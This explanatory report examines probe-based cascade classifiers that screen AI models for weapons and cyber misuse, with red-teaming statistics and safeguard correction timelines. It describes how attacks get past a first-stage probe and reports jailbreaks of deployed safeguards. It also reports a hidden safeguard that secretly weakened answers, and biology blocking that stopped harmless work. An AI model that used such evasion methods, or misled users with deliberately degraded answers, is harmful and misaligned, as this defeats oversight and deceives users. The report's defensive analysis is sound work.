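Probes confuse topic with intent, but this is less serious when a second stage reviews what they flag. A probe that escalates every question about malware wastes some compute, but the second stage can still clear users who are working on defense. A first stage can even be designed to detect only the topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 safeguards for biology began with a fast classifier that checked only whether the content was related to biology.

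### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs. Otherwise, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

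The text classifier does not decide alone. The system combines its raw score (the total before the sigmoid function) with the probe's:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

It refuses the request if the final score is too high. Here are three invented cases, with a refusal threshold of 0.5 after the sigmoid:

| Probe | Classifier | Weighted total | After the sigmoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
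| 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.25 | 0.44 | Continue |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 0.82 | Refuse |
| 5.0 | −3.0 | 1.40 | 0.80 | Refuse |

In the first case, the classifier is confident enough to override the probe. In the third, the classifier is just as confident, but the system still refuses because the probe's score is so high. This works like the upper threshold in the Gemini cascade, except that the effect is gradual rather than abrupt.

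During the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A million exchanges would have gone through it like this:

| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probe scores | 1,000,000 |
| Probe clears | 945,000 |
| Text classifier also reads | 55,000 |
| System clears after the second check | about 54,500 |
| System refuses | about 500 |

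The second check clears about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalates. Most of the 500 it doesn't clear are probably innocent too, since misuse is so rare. If the system instead refused every exchange above the probe's threshold, it would refuse one in 18.

#### Where the savings come from

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, measuring compute relative to the oldest design, which is set to 100. The last column below gives a 95% interval calculated from their counts, which is roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the number of vulnerabilities found.

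| System | Compute | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
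| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. A newer text classifier cut compute to a third, from 150 to about 50. Putting a smaller text classifier in front of it reduced compute to 27.8. Replacing that smaller classifier with a probe reduced it to 3.5, about an eighth as much, which was the largest proportional reduction of the three. The compute formula gives a similar figure of 2.75, which is 5.5% of 50.

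The refusal figures are less favourable to the probe. Anthropic reports that the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 classifiers. It is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for Anthropic's later version of that design. The cascade of two text classifiers had a lower rate than the new system, at about 0.036% of exchanges. The systems ran at different times and mostly on different models, so some of these differences may be due to the traffic.

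### Is the combined system harder to break?

Anthropic calls the new system its most robust so far. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack worked on all eight target questions.

A single vulnerability is too little evidence to support that ranking. The interval for the new system runs from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the measured rates of all three older systems. If the new system had the same rate as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time. The evidence that the new system is more robust than the oldest design is somewhat stronger, but if the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about 15% of the time.

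Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every attempt as independent. The red-teamers averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The questions and rewards also changed after the first two systems.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the only successful attack on the new system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest on any other system. But the oldest design had 13 successful attacks, and the fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one even if all the attacks are equally hard to find.

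Pooling the three systems that judge the response together with the prompt gives a clearer result. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design with separate input and output classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in favour of the newer designs would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for exchange classifiers, but it does not show that adding a probe made them more robust. It is safer to conclude that the probe cut computation by a factor of eight without any visible loss of robustness.

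### Why two imperfect safeguards can beat one

The set of about 7,000 old red-teaming exchanges is better evidence that the probe adds accuracy, because every combination faced the same attacks. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of two text classifiers took more compute and helped only a little.

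The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with a Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same exchanges. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though all three learned from similar data. This agrees with the early comparison in *Activation Monitoring*.

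A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each classifier's score equals the correct score plus a random error of typical size s, and the two errors have a correlation of r. The error of the average is then

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

Averaging two classifiers reduces the typical error by less than 3% when their correlation is 0.9, by 13% when it is 0.5, and by 29% when it is zero. A second classifier therefore helps little if it nearly always agrees with the first, however accurate it is.

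The developer also has to choose how to combine the verdicts. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one classifier | 90% | 1% |
| Flag if either one does | 99% | 1.99% |
| Flag only if both do | 81% | 0.01% |

Acting on a flag from either classifier is too sensitive for a service with mostly innocent users, and requiring both to flag misses more attacks. Averaging their scores is a compromise, because a very high score from one can outweigh a mildly low score from the other, and two moderate scores can together justify a refusal.

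Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the same attacks on which they measured the results, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. A bigger limitation is that someone attacking the combined system will look for prompts that evade both parts, and the correlation on old attacks does not measure how hard such prompts are to find.

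On the same data, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. A saving that large requires escalating only about 1% of traffic. Anthropic escalates 5.5% in production, so the saving there is closer to a factor of 18.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that combining their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. The cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, and it could outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

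These two figures don't fit the simple cost formula, under which escalating 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The figures may come from different threshold settings. The escalated prompts may also be shorter than average, which could affect the cost a lot because the test prompts vary so much in length.

Results on the separate test sets showed that the probe and Flash have different weaknesses. When the probe is confident, it is apparently often right where Flash is wrong. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the cascade's error, so even a developer with unlimited compute would want the probe to decide some cases.

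Kramár and colleagues first tried escalating inputs whose probe scores fell within a set distance of the probe's usual threshold, on either side. They then set the lower and upper thresholds separately, which let them account for the different harms of missing an attack and flagging an innocent user. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's extra reasoning tokens.

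As with the probes alone, the error bars are too wide to rank these systems with confidence. The researchers also used the test results to identify the best settings. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it may make the cascade's results slightly better than they would be on new data.

### Getting past the first stage

The main objection to a cascade is that the second stage never checks attacks that the first stage misses. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. If an attack is designed to evade the probe, the system's catch rate could be close to zero. Researchers have already found adaptive attacks that a probe missed every time.

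A cascade can also be vulnerable even if each classifier in it comes with a proof that small changes to an input won't alter its answer. Mangal and colleagues found this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022), which Kramár and colleagues cite.

The usual answer is to set the first threshold low. For the cascade of two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data. In the production system, an attack has to score lower on the probe than the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic to avoid escalation. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, would get past a probe that refuses at 0.5 but not one that escalates at 0.1. The attacker also has to keep the score low for the whole answer, because the probe keeps scoring the text as the model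 writes it.

A low threshold helps most against attacks that only partly reduce the probe's score. It does little against an attack that makes a harmful exchange look entirely ordinary to the probe, and a developer who chooses the threshold using old attacks may not know such an attack exists. When Anthropic first reported in 2025 that probes worked well as the first stage of a cascade, its researchers said they still needed to test the probes against adaptive attacks.

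The developer therefore has to red-team the whole system, since an attacker only has to get past the parts that run. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system were a test of this kind. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. These results are encouraging, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the previous cascade even though participants in its bug bounty had not.

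Whole-system tests can also find faults in the software that connects the parts. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let harmful answers through even when the classifiers worked correctly. A cascade has more connections than a single classifier, so it has more places for such bugs.

Keeping some safeguards outside the cascade adds further protection. The model may still refuse a request that the probe clears. Self-assessment, which Anthropic runs after each answer, does not depend on the probe's score. A developer could also send a random sample of cleared exchanges to the text classifier. A 1% sample would add only 0.01 · c₂ to the average cost. The sample would not stop many attacks, but it could reveal a method that attackers were using repeatedly.

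### What happens after a flag

The right threshold depends on what a flag does. A developer can accept many more false flags if each one only starts a second check than if each one ends a conversation. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it responds to flags, but on its pages for users it generally refers to "classifiers" without saying which of them include probes.

#### Stopping the answer or changing the model

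The strictest immediate response is to block the request or stop the answer partway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 completely block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger one with text somebody else wrote.

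For most other flags on these models, the system reruns the request on a less capable model. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests flagged on Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation at that point, the system may fall back again.

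Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes a false flag less disruptive, because a legitimate user still gets an answer. It also limits what an attacker gains. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations because the classifiers kept sending the work to Opus 4.8. But the fallback adds no protection against tasks that the weaker model can do and does not refuse.

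Developers who use the API see a refusal whether a classifier blocks them or the model itself refuses. According to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, a separate field identifies the classifier responsible. If an application stops working, this field can help its developer decide whether to rephrase the request or report a false flag.

Anthropic also tried a response that was hidden from users. When Fable 5 launched, its system card said that the service would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks. A hidden response gives an attacker less information about what triggered the safeguard, but an innocent user may rely on a deliberately weakened answer and has no reason to report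 the false positive.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges for requests blocked by the classifiers for biology, frontier model development and the extraction of reasoning, but not for those blocked for cybersecurity. It limits the charge to the categories with the lowest false positive rates because it would otherwise charge many innocent users.

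#### Human review and action on accounts

A person can consider evidence that an automatic system lacks, but there are too many flags for people to review them all in real time. At 500 flags per million exchanges, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would produce 50,000 flags daily. If each took five minutes to review, the service would need more than 500 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Developers therefore group flags by account and put the most serious cases first.

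An account's history can lead to looser safeguards as well as stricter ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access with fewer blocks once Anthropic has checked who they are and what work they do. Since October 2026 it has had three levels, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that wants Specialized Access.

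This partly solves the problem of an attacker and a hired tester sending the same words, because the system can treat them differently according to who they are. In return, approved users generally have to accept human review of automated flags. The programme is open to only a few customers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support such review. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access later, which is a milder response to repeated suspicious flags than closing the account.

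### Who uses probes in production

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use probes to detect cyber misuse of their deployed models. Anthropic has also used them to detect requests for help with weapons.

Anthropic announced its cyber probes in February 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In that announcement, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe them as a way to detect specific harms at scale. Cyber Security News reports six new probes.

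At that point the probes mainly helped Anthropic's safeguards team find and act on misuse. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company might also block malicious traffic in real time, and warned that this would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. In April, Anthropic combined probes with restricted access, offering Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card, describes probes that monitored three categories of use. By the time it released Fable 5 to the public in June, Anthropic was using a probe and a separate classifier together to decide which cyber requests to block.

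## How quickly a safeguard can be corrected

A developer can correct a probe by refitting a small set of weights, while correcting a trained refusal usually means changing the whole model. But refitting is only one step in a correction, and it often takes little of the total time.

### The correction cycle

Suppose a security researcher reports a prompt that gets attack code out of a model. The developer confirms the report, collects or generates similar examples, labels them and retrains the safeguard. They then check how many harmless exchanges the new version flags, run it on live traffic without acting on its flags, and release it. A complaint about needless blocking starts the same cycle, except that the developer collects harmless examples.

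| Step | Probe | Separate classifier | Guarded model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | User reports, red-teaming, offline checks | The same | The same |
| Gather examples | Texts, and the guarded model's activations for them | Texts | Texts, each with a good response |
| Label | Harmful or harmless | Harmful or harmless | Preferred responses |
| Retrain | Thousands of weights, or hundreds of thousands | Often billions | Billions, usually more than a classifier has |
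| Check for side effects | False flags | False flags | Needless refusals and all the model's other abilities |
| Run in shadow | Almost no extra compute | The compute of a smaller model | The compute of a second guarded model |
| Release | Replace the probe's weights | Replace the classifier | Replace the model that customers use |

Noticing an attack and collecting labeled examples of it take about as long for a probe as for a text classifier. Suppose that, for either safeguard, the developer needs ten days to notice an attack, four to gather and label examples, five to test the new version and one to release it. If retraining a text classifier takes two days and refitting a probe takes an hour, the whole correction takes 22 days for the classifier and just over 20 for the probe. Training 48 times as fast shortens the correction by only about 9%.

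Testing needs a lot of traffic because acceptable false positive rates are low. The developer needs about 440,000 harmless exchanges for each version to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.06% with reasonable confidence. A service that handles 100 million exchanges a day receives that many in about six minutes. But those six minutes include few of the people who use the service at other hours or for unusual work, so a shadow run has to last longer than it takes to collect the sample. Anthropic's shadow run of its probe-based system lasted a month.

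Developers rarely publish how long corrections take. Anthropic has given rough times for two corrections to Fable 5's classifiers, and each correction took weeks. OpenAI supplied a corrected GPT-6.2 Astra variant a week after SecureBio's preliminary findings, although it may not have retrained the model. There seem to be no published times for retraining and releasing a production probe, so the main reason to think probes can be corrected quickly is that they are small.

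### From a new threshold to a new probe

The quickest change is to move the threshold, which takes minutes and needs no new training data. In the earlier invented example of a day's traffic, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 10 more of the 100 attacks but flags 1,500 more harmless exchanges. This could be a reasonable emergency measure, especially if a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier. Lowering the threshold doesn't help against an attack that scores as low as ordinary traffic.

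Similarly, Anthropic wrote in July that it can change the size of its classifiers' safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It has also promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It hasn't said what those mitigations would be, but a wider margin is an obvious candidate.

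#### Adding examples and retraining

The next quickest change is to add examples of the new attack and retrain. The most relevant experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), used text-based defences instead of probes. It tested six kinds of jailbreak on three guarded models, giving each defence as few as one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update the defence.

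The best method was fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, a text classifier with 8 billion weights. With one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants, such as a switch from one cipher to another. If half of all attempts had succeeded before the update, 0.2% of new attacks of the same kinds would succeed after it, compared with 3.2% of variants.

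One of the other methods closely resembles a linear probe. An embedding model summarises each prompt as a list of numbers, and the method computes a weighted sum of them. This method lost much more of its effectiveness on variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. This suggests that probes may have the same weakness, but the evidence is indirect because the guarded model probably understands a disguised request better than the embedding model does.

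All the methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was very small for the fine-tuned classifier, but Peng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may have adapted it to WildChat. They used conversations from that collection both to train the classifier and to measure refusals.

#### Adding a second probe

Adding a second probe usually takes longer than retraining an existing one, because the developer has to define a new category, label data for it and choose another threshold. The first probe stays unchanged and still catches everything it did before, but each new probe adds false flags. Anthropic took this approach on a larger scale when it added six probes for cyber misuse alongside Claude Opus 4.6, as Cyber Security News reported.

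### Editing rules instead of retraining

Some changes of policy don't need a new probe if the developer can recombine existing ones. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a system for this, modelled on the rules that security teams share for detecting malware and network attacks. It uses a small neural network to detect 23 elements in the guarded model's activations, such as making a threat, writing content, or telling someone to click on something. Written rules then combine the elements. The rule for phishing, for example, is

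flag if the model is creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR discussing personal information)

If this rule flags too many harmless newsletters, a developer can edit it in minutes. The developer can also see which elements triggered a flag and at which tokens, which a single probe score doesn't show.

How a rule combines its elements greatly affects its errors. Suppose each element is wrongly detected in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. At least one of the three elements in brackets is then detected in about 14% of harmless conversations. Requiring the first element as well reduces the false positive rate to about 0.7%. By default, the elements can appear anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages in a long chat might satisfy a rule together.

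Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse, and included harmless conversations on closely related topics to check for false alarms. With Mistral 7B as the guarded model, the rules flagged less than 1% of these harmless conversations on average. A more conventional classifier, trained on activations from whole categories of misuse, flagged 7% of them, and 35% of those related to phishing.

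These results are promising, but GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the test conversations may resemble the training examples more than real misuse would. The system also flagged 8.8% of UltraChat, a separate collection of general conversations. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 88,000 false flags, far too many for the system to block users directly.

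The developer can edit rules without retraining only if the elements they need already exist. For example, they might want an element for impersonating a company, to distinguish phishing from a company's real emails. If that element didn't exist, they would have to write examples of it (Rozenfeld and colleagues used 300 per element) and retrain the detector. An accompanying tool can automate this by having a language model propose elements and rules and write the examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues also found that English examples worked nearly as well for conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, so developers could avoid repeating the work for each language.

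### Searching for a better design

Changing a probe's design is the slowest of these corrections. It makes sense when more examples don't fix the problem, such as when a probe misses short attacks in long prompts because it averages its scores. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to automate much of the design work for Gemini's probes.

The search started with a program for a simple attention probe. AlphaEvolve generated variations, trained and scored them, and used the best ones as examples for the next round. After about 2,500 designs, it had closed roughly half the gap between the original probe's test error and the lowest error the researchers thought possible.

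The researchers chose a score for the search to optimise that excluded jailbreaks and long ordinary prompts. The final probe did worse than an ordinary attention probe on both, and a probe from earlier in the search missed 42% of the old jailbreaks. The final probe was better overall, but a developer who looked only at the search score would not have noticed these failures.

Some of the apparent progress was also luck, because a search that keeps the highest scorer will sometimes keep a probe with lucky starting weights. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by training each design several times. In a related search for jailbreak prompts, AlphaEvolve found prompts so long that they crashed the server. The scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, which rewarded these prompts, so the researchers had to change it.

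They describe a "large overhead" in preparing such a search. They would run a small search, compare its results with measurements it wasn't optimising, fix the problems and then try a larger one. Automation saves people from inventing thousands of designs by hand, but people still have to decide what a good design is and check that the search has found one.

### Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic corrected Fable 5's safeguards several times within three months of its release:

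| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| June 11 | Anthropic replaces a hidden safeguard with a visible one | 2 |
| June 12 | The US imposes export controls and Anthropic suspends access | 3 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | 22 |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces a more precise biology classifier | 59 |
| September 1 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1, which has updated cyber safeguards | 84 |

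#### The withdrawal and the new cyber classifier

The US government restricted access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

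Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. It found that other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the most serious output in Amazon's report. It also believes the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as part of the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to check.

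Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. The classifier also produces more false flags during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the models' return as coming with "added security limitations".

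If Anthropic began this work after the model's release, the new classifier took at most 22 days. Training it may have taken far less time, because Anthropic was also reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and the model could not return until the export controls were lifted. The dates therefore show that a developer can correct an add-on safeguard within about three weeks, but not how quickly Anthropic could have done so without the government's involvement.

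#### Fewer blocks in biology

In biology, the main problem was false flags. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so it could release the model without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task.

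Anthropic says its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to block and allow, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. The process took "several weeks". In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model.

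The update mostly helps students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement or whether the new classifier misses more misuse.

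The successor model, Fable 5.1, is more capable, so it has an even wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Even so, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also changed its policy to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

#### Were these probes?

From the start, Fable 5's cyber safeguards combined a probe with a separate text classifier, according to the system card. The June announcement says only that Anthropic trained an "improved safety classifier", which could mean the probe, the text classifier or both. The August announcement doesn't mention probes.

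The Fable 5 case is therefore evidence about how quickly developers can correct add-on safeguards in general, but it doesn't show that a probe is quicker to correct than a text classifier. It also supports the argument for keeping some safeguards outside the model they protect, since Anthropic doesn't describe retraining Fable 5 itself for either correction.

### What limits the speed

A probe works only with the activations it was trained on, so the developer needs to refit and retest it whenever the guarded model's weights change. Fine-tuning alone can break a probe, as Llorente-Saguer's results on Gemma 3 showed. A developer who retrains the model to improve its refusals may therefore have to correct the probe as well.

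A developer can reuse the labelled text for a new model, but has to train a new probe. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same examples and rules with four guarded models, and collected activations and trained a detector for each one. A text classifier is easier to carry over. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic could have kept a text classifier unchanged between the two, but any probe would have needed new weights. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and at that pace a developer would have to retrain its probes several times a year.

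#### Fitting only the known attack

A quick correction may stop only the attack that prompted it. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for variations on it. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, even the best defence was less effective against variants.

Developers can prepare for variants of an attack by generating their own. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic took a collection of harmful exchanges and added versions that imitated the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. Peng and colleagues found that generating more imitations of each observed attack made their best defence much stronger. But these methods cover only the variations that the generating model produces, and an attacker may think of others.

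Some failures can't be corrected quickly. Anthropic's proposed severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. For example, if a model can read a cipher that the developer's classifiers can't, a few new training examples may not fix the problem. Speed also matters less when a single successful attack is disastrous. Correcting a spam filter within a day prevents most of the harm from a new kind of spam, but a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once the model has given them.

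#### Labelling and deciding what to allow

Labelling can easily take longer than training a probe. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short attack prompts and hard negatives. If an expert needs two minutes per prompt, labelling the 1,928 attacks in their training set takes about 64 hours. Generated attacks need less work because the developer already knows what the generator was asked to produce, but someone still has to check that rewording hasn't made the request harmless.

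People have to agree on the rules before they can label training examples. Much of the work on Fable 5's biology classifier went into deciding which requests to allow, and a faster training method would not have sped up those decisions. Deciding the rules is also a large part of correcting a probe, since a probe trained on the old labels will reproduce the old policy.

An exemption may help an individual professional sooner than a better classifier would. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its Cyber Verification Program, or ask for more information, within seven business days. Approved users then get fewer blocks without having to wait for an improved classifier, but the exemption doesn't correct the existing classifier or change anyone else's safeguards.

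### Telling users what has changed

At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers about developing frontier models and did not tell users it was doing so. Anthropic's fastest correction to the model was to replace this hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. The changelog in the system card is dated June 11, two days after the release.

The episode shows how easily a developer can change a deployed model's behaviour without giving users a new model. This is useful in an emergency, but it also lets the developer make changes that nobody outside the company knows about. A programmer who receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own code. A researcher who tests the model in June and again in August may get different results under the same model name and wrongly conclude that the model itself has changed.

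Developers have a reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published exactly which features of a prompt its classifiers respond to, attackers could use that to evade them. But telling users that a safeguard was triggered reveals much less than describing how it works. With its visible fallback, Anthropic tells the user which model answered, and in June and August it announced whether to expect more false flags or fewer.

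A more useful record would give the date of every significant change, the kinds of request affected, and the rates of false flags before and after. Anthropic's changelog lists the sections it revised to reflect the switch, but the new description replaces the old one. The card describes the hidden version mainly in a section about the model's own welfare. Someone who first reads the card today will therefore learn that the safeguard changed, but little about what it originally did to users' requests.

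Outside testers can privately examine the details of changes that could help attackers if published in full. Anthropic has said that when it finds significant jailbreaks, it will share the safeguards it builds in response with the US government for independent testing. This would help check whether a correction works, but ordinary users wouldn't learn from it why a request that worked last week no longer does.
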